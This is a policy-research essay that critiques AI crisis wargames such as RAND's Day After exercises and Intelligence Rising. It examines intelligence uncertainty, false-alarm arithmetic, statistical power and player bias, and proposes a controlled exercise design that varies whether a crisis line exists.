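In a scripted exercise, such as RAND's Day After series, the organisers decide beforehand what the breakthrough is and when a briefing will reveal it to the players. Smith and colleagues explain that each scenario represents both an acute crisis for the United States and "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future". That makes sense for a two-hour session, since few senior officials would want to spend it on a rumour that came to nothing. But it means the organisers have already settled whether the event is real and whether it matters, which is the hardest part of deciding whether to intervene. In Cyber Surprise, the players doubted LING MAO's capabilities but had no reason to question its existence.

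A scripted exercise can leave some questions for players to settle. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues made players judge whether an American company had built what it claimed. But the claim was already the main item at an emergency meeting, whereas real officials must first work out which of many reports deserve a meeting.

Scripts also tend to resolve uncertainty at a set point. In the first turn, the Robot Insurgency players did not know who had attacked them. They learned from the second inject, so a committee that waited was sure to find out. A real committee that waits may get a second report as ambiguous as the first, or nothing. Players who know the format could become too willing to wait for facts and, because they trust the briefing, too ready to act on the information they have.

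A single adjective describing a rival's AI can have a large effect on how players act. In Ba's Maze, a wargame at William & Mary, an American university, players on the Blue team distrusted and disregarded the advice of their own AI tool, but the "advanced" status of the opposing team's AI seriously influenced what they did. The organisers considered emphasising the threat from the opponent's AI in future versions. That might make the game livelier, but any intervention threshold found this way would reflect how strongly the organisers had worded the threat.

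Players also expect to act. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a strong bias toward action in wargames that "runs contrary to reality". A script that opens with a breakthrough adds to this bias, because "wait and see" sounds like refusing to take part.

### Dice on a technology tree

In Intelligence Rising, chance determines when a breakthrough happens. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, the designers set the technology tree and the odds. Players choose where to assign their researchers, publicly or secretly, and then roll dice.

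This makes the timing uncertain. A team that gives a project one die per turn has a one-in-three chance of success each time, so it has about a 30 per cent chance of still waiting after three turns. A rival that doesn't know about the project can't work out those odds.

But players in tree games know nearly everything except when a breakthrough will happen. They can see which technologies are possible and in what order, and a card lists each product's effects. Nobody discovers that AGI needed something missing from the tree, or that a box everyone had ignored was the last step. A team that learns its rival still lacks two prerequisites knows it has some time. A real government cannot count the remaining steps, because the researchers doing the work don't know how many there are.

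Turns can also be too long. IAPS thinks that if AI systems began to speed up AI research, the takeoff would probably last months or years, long enough for a rival to notice and respond. In a game with two-year turns, an eight-month takeoff could start and finish between moves. The players would then never have to decide what to do during the months when a government would have partial evidence and could still act.

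### An umpire's judgement

Before they built the tree, Avin and colleagues spent about two years running games in which the facilitator decided almost everything, based on a "world model", or set of beliefs about how AI develops and how the world would respond. The designers tried to keep those beliefs sound by following AI research. Players learned the results privately or in a "world update" at the start of the next turn.

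An umpire can describe an unclear situation better than dice can. In one Cambridge game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in the fictional year 2035 with newspaper reports that somebody had developed AGI. Several sources had confirmed it, but their confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. A real government would probably receive similarly unclear information, which a die or tree would not have produced.

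The disadvantage is that the exercise then depends on one person's opinions. An umpire who expects AGI soon will probably introduce it soon, and one who wants a dramatic ending may introduce it just as two teams are about to sign a treaty. Players notice such habits, and after a few turns they may be predicting the umpire instead of the technology. An umpire may also rule out developments that sound silly, even though these may be the ones that would most surprise a government. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people rejected forecasts that differed from their own, though they would have accepted the same events as history.

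### A numerical model of progress

Organisers could instead calculate the rival's capability from a formula. They would choose a starting level, a growth rate and the level that matters, then show players a figure or graph each turn.

Suppose capability starts at 1, doubles every four months, and becomes dangerous at 8. Players who see the figures know they have a year. If it doubles every three months they have nine months, and if it doubles every six months they have 18. This type of model suits analysts who think, as IAPS does, that progress is normally fairly steady and sudden jumps are the exception. But it tends to make a breakthrough seem predictable, so players argue about when it will happen and few ask whether the graph measures the right thing.

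The repeated racing game by Abraham and colleagues has the opposite bias to a smooth capability curve, which gives players perfect warning. In the game, AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round, so ten rounds without it don't help players predict the eleventh. Organisers could combine the two approaches by adding random jumps to the smooth curve. If capability had a 5 per cent chance of quadrupling at once each month, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one such jump within a year. That would surprise players often enough to be interesting, but the 5 per cent would be a guess, and the players' sense of danger would depend on it.

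### What outsiders can see

How much warning an exercise should give depends on what one state can learn about another's AI programme. The physical parts are hard to hide because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Outsiders can also follow where researchers work and what companies publish. But each of these signs has an innocent explanation.

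| What outsiders can see | What it might mean | What else it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchases of advanced chips | A much bigger system is in training | The government is expanding ordinary cloud computing |
| High power use at a data centre | A long training run is under way | The computers are serving customers |
| Leading researchers move to one company or stop publishing | A secret project has begun | The company pays well and guards its trade secrets |
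| A newly published model does well on tests | The country has at least this much capability | The developer prepared the model for those tests |
| A rival's networks suddenly become harder to enter | An AI system is repairing flaws | The rival has run a routine security campaign |

Outsiders cannot see a company's algorithms or its finished but unreleased models unless they have a spy or access to its network. In her chapter of the volume she produced with colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Developers' real progress is in data sets, private code and private computers. A published model shows only the minimum its developer can do.

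The deterrence proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires each state to recognise a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why a state might not.

The first problem is that analysts may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the obvious indicators, but a new algorithm, a new design or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much. Progress may also come in bursts, faster than an intelligence agency can collect and interpret evidence. The work is spread across many sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories by Arnold's count, so each agency has a lot to watch. Watching is also provocative, because a spy checking on a rival's progress looks the same as one stealing the technology.

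False alarms and missed breakthroughs are both dangerous. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. That could set off sabotage and then retaliation. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress, so a lack of alarming evidence is not very reassuring. Worse, each side might attack first because it expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to a breakthrough.

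Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce them through inspections, continuing talks about what each side will not tolerate, and small acts of sabotage that give warning before large ones. They also think there would be time to react, since by most projections AI systems doing their own research would need months or years to produce superintelligence.

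Hendrycks and Khoja are right about where the problem comes from. But under MAIM, states act on what they see, so a mistake about a rival's programme can lead to an attack on it. A state following a resilience strategy such as AGI Rideout would also make mistakes, but they would lead it to over-protect its own data centres. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would help a great deal if the rival agreed to them. If it refused and hardened its data centres instead, they would take this as "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That conclusion seems hasty, since a company might harden a data centre against criminals, or because its government had read about MAIM.

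Kreps draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long "pre-AGI zone", when nobody knows what anybody else has. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster move to AGI could be safer if governments and rival companies could follow it through published test results, training run sizes and other signs.

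Her argument depends heavily on that condition. Speed without openness would shorten the ambiguous period but leave governments less time to understand it. Openness is also what a leading state is most likely to refuse, and Kreps concedes that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not. Still, if she is right about when the danger is greatest, many exercises start too late, because their first inject ends the period in which states are most likely to misjudge each other.

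### How often an alarm would be false

Some arithmetic shows how much a scripted breakthrough leaves out. Suppose that in any given assessment there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has made a breakthrough. Suppose too that the warning system raises an alarm for 80 per cent of real breakthroughs, and for 10 per cent of the cases in which nothing has happened. These numbers are invented, but that would be a good system by the standards of the 1960s analysts who had photographs of the right Chinese plants and misread them. In 1,000 such assessments, the results would on average be:

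| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breakthrough | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No breakthrough | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, so the probability of a breakthrough after an alarm is about 30 per cent. The system does well both when there is a breakthrough and when there isn't, but cases without a breakthrough are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms.

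In the earlier formal example, a state should intervene when the probability that its rival has made a breakthrough is above 0.25 if the expected harm from retaliation and war is low, and above 0.75 if it is moderate. If an alarm leaves that probability at 0.30, the state would attack under the lower threshold and wait under the higher one. If it attacked, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that the rival had made no breakthrough. Players who have read in a script that the breakthrough is real don't have to decide whether to act under this uncertainty.

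Even 30 per cent may be too high, because those thresholds apply to the chance that a rival will gain a *decisive advantage*, and a real breakthrough might not bring one. If half of real breakthroughs bring one, the chance of a decisive advantage after an alarm is 15 per cent, and the state should not attack under either threshold.

A second alarm from an independent source of the same quality would raise the probability of a breakthrough from 30 to 77 per cent, just over the higher threshold. But intelligence sources are often less independent than they look. If both agencies were relying on the same intercepted message, the second alarm would leave the probability at 30 per cent.

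The example also suggests what kind of intelligence to fund. If the agencies caught every breakthrough, the probability of one after an alarm would rise only from 30 to 34 per cent. If they instead cut false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent, it would rise to 68 per cent. Catching every breakthrough still matters because the original system misses one in five. The chance of a breakthrough when there is no alarm is only about 1 per cent, but officials who acted only on alarms would learn of the missed breakthroughs too late or in some other way.

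False alarms also add up over time. A government that made an assessment every three months for two years would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if its rival achieved nothing, assuming the errors were unrelated. Over a full term, a president would be quite likely to face one. Officials would then have to remember that a working system normally produces false alarms, even while the people briefing them were alarmed.

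### How sudden progress has been

The 5 per cent in the example reflects a belief about how often large jumps happen. Past progress is an uncertain guide to their frequency, because the same improvement can look steady or sudden depending on how it is measured.

Suppose an index averages the scores on 50 tests. Over eight months, the best system's score rises from 1 to 72 per cent on one test and by 2 points on each of the others. The index then rises by only about 3 points. An official who looked only at the index would see little that was surprising, while one who followed the single test could reasonably call the change a breakthrough.

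Even the jump on the single test need not mean a sudden improvement. Scores can stay near zero while systems improve, until they are good enough to start passing. If the system's odds of passing each task doubled every month, its score would rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent after three months, 39 per cent after six and 72 per cent after eight. The system would be improving steadily, but most of the rise in its score would come in the last three months.

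The gap between two countries is hard to interpret for the same reason. In this example, a rival four months behind would score only 14 per cent when the leader scored 72, even though it was improving just as fast. Officials who estimated the gap from the models Chinese companies release would also miss any system a company had not released.

A model's score can also depend on the software around it, such as the code that manages its working memory. An outsider who had a copy of a rival's model but not that software could therefore badly underestimate what the rival could do. A state could also make a large advance by improving the software without training a new model, and counting its chips would not reveal the advance.

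Participants at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol thought existing tests were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). They wanted officials to watch instead for particular abilities, such as automating much of research or working independently for long periods. Officials would learn more about what a rival could do this way, but they would still have to find out whether the rival had a system with those abilities.

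DeepSeek's R1 shows that an AI advance can be a surprise without a jump in capability. The Chinese company released the model in January 2025. It had cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less computing infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. AI Frontiers describes the shock to financial markets and the technology industry, and quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, on senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations who professed to be surprised. Many of America's leading AI developers were surprised too. People were startled by who had built the model and how cheaply, and counting chips would miss this kind of advance. An alarm about R1 would have been correct about the breakthrough, but an attack would have been a mistake because the model gave China no decisive advantage.

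#### How old the evidence is

Fast but steady growth can look like a sudden leap to a government that assesses it infrequently. Suppose a rival's capability on some measure doubles every four months, and an intelligence agency assesses it every six months. Just before the next assessment, the rival's capability will be 2 to the power of 6/4, or about 2.8, times what the last one recorded. If the agency also takes two months to write up each assessment, the government's latest data will be eight months old just before the next report arrives, and the rival's capability will be four times what those data show. With monthly assessments and no delay, it would be about 1.2 times.

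Organisers face the same problem when they write scenarios. At that rate of growth, capability would increase eightfold in the 12 months before the earliest Day After scenarios and about 23-fold in the 18 months before the latest. If the script gives China a future system but leaves American companies and network defenders with today's tools, it exaggerates the gap between them. The players in Cyber Surprise who asked how far American models had come were raising this problem.

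IAPS points out that a state could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs gradually, so that its rival never saw a clear moment to intervene. Speakers at the Capitol meeting also expected the most important abilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal. An exercise built around one dramatic announcement cannot show what officials would do if the announcement never came. They might wait for it until it was too late, or treat an arbitrary point as the breakthrough.

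### Putting the doubt back

Organisers can restore much of the missing uncertainty without making the exercise longer. The simplest way is to have someone other than the facilitator secretly draw a card before the session to determine whether the breakthrough is real. If three cards in ten make it real, the odds match those after an alarm in the worked example. Every committee gets the same first report, and later reports depend on the card. The facilitator should not know the result, because players will watch her face for clues.

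If each of six runs had a 30 per cent chance of containing a real breakthrough, there would be a 12 per cent chance that none did. Organisers could instead decide in advance that two of the six would contain one, and draw which two. At the end they would reveal the truth, as Avin and colleagues already do with any hidden facts in their debriefs, and ask players what they had missed. They could then count how many committees had attacked a programme that had made no breakthrough and how many had ignored one that had.

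Some runs should contain no alarm. Players who accept an invitation to a Day After AGI exercise already know what to expect, and a few may recommend sabotage whatever they read. If half the committees recommend sabotage after an alarm, and a fifth would have recommended it without one, the alarm accounts for the other three-tenths of committees.

Senior officials might resent spending two hours playing through an ordinary week. A shorter version would give them ten brief reports about foreign AI programmes and ask them to decide whether to ignore each one, order more intelligence or call a committee meeting. At most one report would describe a real breakthrough. This would test whether officials can judge which reports matter, which they don't have to do when they learn of the breakthrough from a scripted inject.

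Organisers can also easily add conflicting intelligence. Suppose the committee has two independent sources, each as good as the warning system in the example. If one raises an alarm and the other does not, the probability of a breakthrough is about 9 per cent. If both raise alarms, it is 77 per cent. Organisers could give different committees each combination and see whether their advice changes by a similar amount. They could also let players order more spying, with some chance that the rival discovers it and mistakes it for the start of an attack. That would represent Arnold's point that watching a rival can itself cause a crisis, a risk that is missing when organisers simply give committees the information.

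The word "AGI" needs similar treatment, because speakers at the Capitol meeting described it in at least three ways. One imagined the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another imagined "deception machines" that leave governments and armies in lasting confusion. A third imagined a system that automates AI research itself. Organisers could give each committee one of these descriptions and keep all the other evidence the same.

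The answers should differ depending on what AGI means. If it means millions of programmers, the number of chips limits what a rival can do with it, and outsiders can at least partly count chips. If it means automated research, the danger could grow quickly, and a committee would have more reason to worry that its evidence is out of date. If it means deception, the committee should trust its own intelligence less, including the report that a breakthrough has happened. A finding that players "would intervene at AGI" combines all of these cases. Hendrycks and Khoja, who want states to threaten sabotage, call AGI a "vacuous" threshold and would rather tie the threat to AI systems that do AI research without human help. A committee's briefing could avoid the word by describing what the system had done, what it had failed to do and who had tested it.

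Umpires could adopt a rule that Avin and colleagues gave to players. To keep games realistic but not too cautious, they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely. Umpires who followed the same rule for technology would sometimes have to announce developments they doubted. Writing down their odds before the game would help, because they could not then adjust them to suit the story. Organisers with a numerical model could draw the growth rate at random and show players only an imprecise estimate that was several months old.

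Somebody still has to choose the initial 5 per cent, but organisers can test whether players take such a starting estimate into account. They could tell some committees that past experience suggests a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough and others 20 per cent, then give them all the same alarm. With the same warning system as before, the first group should then put the chance at about 7 per cent and the second at about 67 per cent. If both groups gave the same advice, they would probably be responding to the alarm and ignoring how likely a breakthrough was before it.

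## How far exercise results can be trusted

None of these tests would settle much if organisers ran them only a handful of times, and most published AI exercises have been run no more often than that. Smith and colleagues say in a footnote that they won't judge which policies are best until they have enough runs of a single scenario. They don't say how many that is, but the earlier estimate of 42 committees in each group gives some idea.

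### How many runs a threshold claim needs

That estimate comes from a standard formula. Let p₁ be the rate of intervention without a change to the scenario, such as a deadline, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. The number of runs they need in each condition is then roughly

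n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two standards. If the rates are 30 and 60 per cent, as in the earlier example, the top of the fraction is about 3.78 and the bottom is 0.09, so n is 42. Smaller differences need far more runs.

| Rates of intervention in the two conditions | Runs in each condition | Players in total, at 12 a run |
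|---|---|---|
| 30% and 45% | 163 | 3,912 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 1,008 |
| 30% and 80% | 15 | 360 |

RAND held six sessions each of Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, which is too few to meet this standard whatever the result. If organisers gave three committees a deadline and three none, the most lopsided result would be that all three with the deadline chose sabotage and none of the others did. But if the deadline had no effect and three of the six committees happened to favour sabotage, all three would still land in the same group one time in ten. If all six had played the same version and four had chosen sabotage, the true rate of choosing sabotage could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent.

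Shenk and colleagues (2026) ran another Day After scenario, Viral Uplift, ten times with 119 players. If ten runs were split evenly between two conditions, and an outcome had a 30 per cent chance of occurring under one and a 60 per cent chance under the other, the chance of detecting that difference would be about 8 per cent.

Finding a threshold is harder still, because organisers have to measure how the rate changes as the evidence gets stronger. Testing five levels of evidence with 42 runs each would take 210 runs, and would estimate each rate only to within about 15 percentage points.

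Organisers can learn something from fewer sessions if players write down their own recommendations before anybody speaks. Each recommendation then counts as a separate observation, and eight sessions of 12 people would be enough to detect the difference between 30 and 60 per cent. This would measure what individuals think on first reading the report, but the committee might decide something else after an hour's argument. Once players have talked, their 12 votes are no longer independent, so organisers can't count them separately.

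Runs also have to be the same to count as repeated observations. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its list of options between sessions to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible if the aim is a better discussion, but it means that even the four runs of that scenario are not quite four observations of the same exercise.

### Who plays, and who runs the game

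More runs would not help if they all shared the same bias. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked first for current and former American officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in the subject and people its own AI experts recommended. This is a reasonable way to find informed players, but these players may be more inclined than most officials to believe a report of a breakthrough.

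Shamir and colleagues ran sessions in Europe, so not every player was American, but those sessions had no Chinese side either. When the Robot Insurgency players wanted to head off Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait, they relied on an American guess about what Beijing would do during a cyberattack on Los Angeles.

The hardest problem to fix is that the stakes are invented. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, but the players know these are fictional and return to their jobs two hours later. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a review of research on wargaming, calls it a leap to conclude that players would behave like policymakers who faced the destruction of cities and millions of deaths. It is unclear whether a real president would be more cautious than the players, because the deaths would be real, or more desperate, because the threat would be real too.

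Some testimony suggests that exercises can be realistic. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in the strategist Thomas Schelling's games only a few months earlier, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. This is one man's impression, but few people have been able to compare such games with a real crisis.

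Tecott also worries about the people who decide what happens after each move. They work quickly, out of the players' sight and with their own teaching or research goals, and they sometimes push a game in the direction they want. The facilitator who told China's player in Intelligence Rising that other countries would condone an attack may have done this. In the Day After exercises, the options prepared by the committee's fictional staff have a similar influence.

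Organisers' beliefs about AI also affect the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give Intelligence Rising two purposes, to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. The second can interfere with the first, because a designer who wants to worry players has a reason to write rules under which races end badly. The three facilitators also say that running the games made them much more concerned about a military conflict over AI. They may have learned this from the players, but it could also be the effect of spending four years watching outcomes that their own rules produced.

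RAND is more guarded and describes AGI as technically credible but uncertain. But its donors include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have funded efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and there is no evidence that they do. Donors can still shape a field by choosing which questions to fund. Smith and colleagues focused on loss of control in Robot Insurgency because people often describe the potential risk as very large. A funder who thought AGI was decades away might have preferred an exercise about a false alarm.

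Readers can't easily check for any of these biases, because the published accounts mostly summarise discussion. Predd and colleagues write that players in Two Moonshots "often" advocated capital investment, which could mean most players in every run or a few talkative players. Smith and colleagues are more specific in reporting that two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed how the public would react. But their notetakers also recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied. Analysts decided afterwards which judgements had mattered most, and another analyst with the same notes might have chosen different ones.

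### What the organisers say in reply

RAND answers most of this by saying it never meant the exercises to measure anything so precisely. Girven says their aim is preparedness, and RAND offers only observations and hypotheses from Breakwater. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and that a wide mix of players then helps because people with different experience notice different gaps. An article in War on the Rocks similarly distinguishes between games that teach, games that explore a new problem, and games that organisers repeat many times to draw inferences.

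A small, unrepresentative group is good enough for exploration. If one player in one run points out that the government has no way to shut down only the compromised robots, that gap exists whatever the other players thought. That reasoning doesn't apply to a claim about when officials would intervene, because support for such a claim depends on how many players would intervene and how closely they resemble the people who would decide.

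Girven also writes that each run "adds data" to a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI. If so, the usual standards for data apply. With nine scenarios, changes between runs, and no published votes, the sessions will build that base very slowly.

### What research on wargames has found

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, assess wargames as a scientific method. As Tecott summarises them, they define wargames as games whose human players are immersed in a scenario, bound by rules and motivated by the consequences of what happens. They think such games have high *ecological validity* (people behave in them much as they would outside) because games are more immersive than surveys, senior players resemble real decision-makers, players argue with each other as officials do, and players face the results of their choices.

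Each of the AI exercises has some of these advantages. A Day After session reproduces the committee argument well and sometimes includes the right people, but the players' decisions don't affect the next turn, so it arguably falls outside the definition. In Intelligence Rising, the players' decisions have many consequences, but very few of the players are officials.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott thinks this understates what games can do, because researchers who repeat a well-designed game many times and vary one factor should be able to revise their estimate of that factor's effect, which is a modest kind of prediction. She would not use games to study a question that already has plenty of real-world evidence, but there is no such body of evidence on attacks on a rival's AI programme.

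The best evidence on why the choice of players matters comes from Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). He read the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many of which included senior officials, to find out why players held back from using nuclear weapons. Ludvik reports that players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, the view that nuclear weapons were militarily unnecessary in nine, damage to their reputation in eight, ethics in only three, and the danger of setting a precedent in one. These officials and officers were much more cautious than the undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

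Both findings bear on AI exercises. If officials are again more cautious than other people, the many students and analysts who take part will make intervention look more likely than it is. And if officials hold back mostly because they fear retaliation, an exercise in which nobody can retaliate removes their main reason for restraint, or at least leaves them to imagine it.

Ludvik points out that the published scenario for one game is little more than the words "Poland crisis", so readers can't tell whether it was surprising that nobody used nuclear weapons. He also considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. Pauly had extensive records in which the players explained themselves, so analysts with only a notetaker's summary will probably do worse.

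It is also hard to say how far a game's design determines its result. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language (2021)* compares two kinds of game that RAND staged in the 1950s, which led to opposite results on nuclear use. But in one of Pauly's games, DETEX, the organisers tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe as possible, and the American team still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks. So players can resist a design that strongly favours one choice. If a scenario were written to favour sabotage, officials' refusal would therefore be more informative than their agreement.

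### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

A good exercise may also change nothing. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games on war in Southeast Asia. The players included General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who had looked for ways to stop China from getting the bomb. An archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day game in April 1964 with three teams of about 15 people, in which umpires could decide outcomes as they saw fit.

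In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) found that the results of a series of Vietnam wargames hardly varied, even when the scenarios, rules and players changed. In the games, bombing failed to defeat the communists, and the United States ended up in a long and costly war. The Hoover Institution, which holds the records, credits the series with anticipating the dates when the bombing began and the Marines landed at Da Nang, as well as a commitment of up to 500,000 troops.

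Two of the players, CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball, lost confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked his boss why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless and biased. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. A CIA history concludes that policymakers ignored game results that didn't support their enthusiasm for bombing.

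One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to airpower. It had some basis, because umpires decided what the bombing achieved, and anyone who distrusted them could distrust the result. The historian Mark Moyar explains Johnson's decision differently. He argues that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought abandoning South Vietnam would be far worse, because the rest of Asia would follow. In the threshold formula, SIGMA informed estimates of whether an attack would work (q) and its cost (C), but on Moyar's account Johnson's decision depended on the loss from doing nothing (L). An exercise on AI could fail in the same way. A president who is sure that coming second to China would be intolerable may sabotage its AI development even if many committees found that the cost would be high.

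Schneider warns against judging a game by whether its forecast came true. People remember the SIGMA series partly because its forecast did, and they might well have forgotten it if it had wrongly predicted a disaster.

### Whether rehearsing an attack makes one more likely

The Global Times editors feared that talk of striking data centres would carry over into policy. Research on wargames partly supports this fear. Schneider and Ganz write that games signal to a rival that a state is working out what it would take to fight and win, and that they are often the first step towards a decision to use force.

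Leaders often use nuclear weapons in scenarios, though no leader has done so in reality since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, says this is because scenario writers begin after the decision to use them, so the decision is "assumed rather than contested". He wants every such scenario to explain why its leaders would do what real ones did not do in dozens of wars and crises. CNAS similarly recommends an exercise on "when and how" the United States might intervene, but leaves out whether it should. Officials who take part could easily come away thinking that others had already decided whether to intervene.

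One argument for holding these exercises is that leaders who have never rehearsed the decision may still have to make it, with less time and worse information. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, argues that senior civilians in particular need to practise, because policymakers rarely pay enough attention to the psychology of deterrence.

The historical record mostly supports the reply. Playing SIGMA made McCone and Ball less keen on bombing. Officials who thought through a nuclear attack in Pauly's games found reasons to hold back, and the 1964 decision to leave China's nuclear sites alone followed more than a year of staff work. But SIGMA had an enemy team that could frustrate American plans, and the work on China included a careful case against attacking. Players have less reason for second thoughts in an exercise where nobody retaliates. The objection is therefore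 strongest against the short committee format, which is also the easiest to run.

The risk of alarming China is harder to address. Chinese officials can't see what an American committee concluded and may assume the worst, and a secret exercise would look even worse if it leaked. Washington could lessen the alarm by including restraint and negotiation among the possible outcomes, and saying so. On balance the exercises seem worth running, provided that the players can decide not to intervene and somebody represents the country they might attack. Organisers could also test the critics' concerns by asking each player privately, before the exercise and again a few months later, how willing they would be to support a strike. If players became more willing, rehearsal would be doing some of the harm that the critics fear.

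### A better test

A crisis line would be a good factor to vary. The Robot Insurgency players wanted one, and the American and Chinese governments have started to build something like it. In May 2026, as CNAS notes, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In half the runs, the American and Chinese teams could reach each other through such a line within minutes, and in the other half they would have no line. Messages sent over the line would get through, but the Chinese team would be free to stall or lie.

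Live players would represent China in every run, and some would be specialists who have studied its leadership or negotiated with it. Good specialists are scarce, so the same people would probably play several times. Each should play equally often with and without the line, so that one person's habits aren't mistaken for an effect of the line.

The Americans would always begin with the same report of a Chinese breakthrough. In half the runs it would be false, and only the Chinese team would know. With 42 runs in each condition, the test would look like this:

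| | Working crisis line | No crisis line |
|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough is real | 21 runs | 21 runs |
| There is no breakthrough | 21 runs | 21 runs |

The false reports don't require extra runs. Both columns contain the same mixture of real and false reports, so organisers can still compare all 42 runs in one column with all 42 in the other. They would learn less about whether the line helps Americans tell a real breakthrough from a false one, because with groups of 21 they could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 per cent against 72.

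Each American player would vote privately after reading the report, after the discussion and after China's first move. Each time, they would also write down how likely they thought the breakthrough was and how likely sabotage was to succeed. They would not see a list of options until they had voted once, so organisers could count how many proposed sabotage unprompted. The shift between the first and second votes would show how much the discussion mattered, though separating the chair's influence from everyone else's would require repeating the exercise with different chairs. The main result would be whether the committee had ordered any intervention by the end. Organisers should announce this measure in advance so that they cannot pick whichever comparison looks most striking afterwards.

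The organizers should publish the briefings, rules and vote counts after the last run, so that no player can read them beforehand. With five Americans and three people playing China in each run, 84 runs would require 672 player places, somewhat more than the 580 people in the experiment on nuclear command systems. That is a lot for one institution, but four could share the work at 21 runs each. At least one of the four should have staff who doubt that AGI is near, and different donors from the others. Most of the players would have to be analysts, so a few extra runs with senior officials would help show whether officials are again more cautious.

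If most committees chose sabotage, publishing their votes would give Beijing a new reason to protect its programme or prepare its own attack. But both governments would benefit from knowing how often Americans in the exercises attacked in response to a breakthrough that had never happened, and whether a telephone call prevented such attacks.

Organisers would then need to repeat the test with a different scenario because, as Tecott points out, players may behave differently if the imagined war starts in another way. For example, a crisis line that resolves a dispute over a suspicious data centre might be useless once American banks have started to fail.
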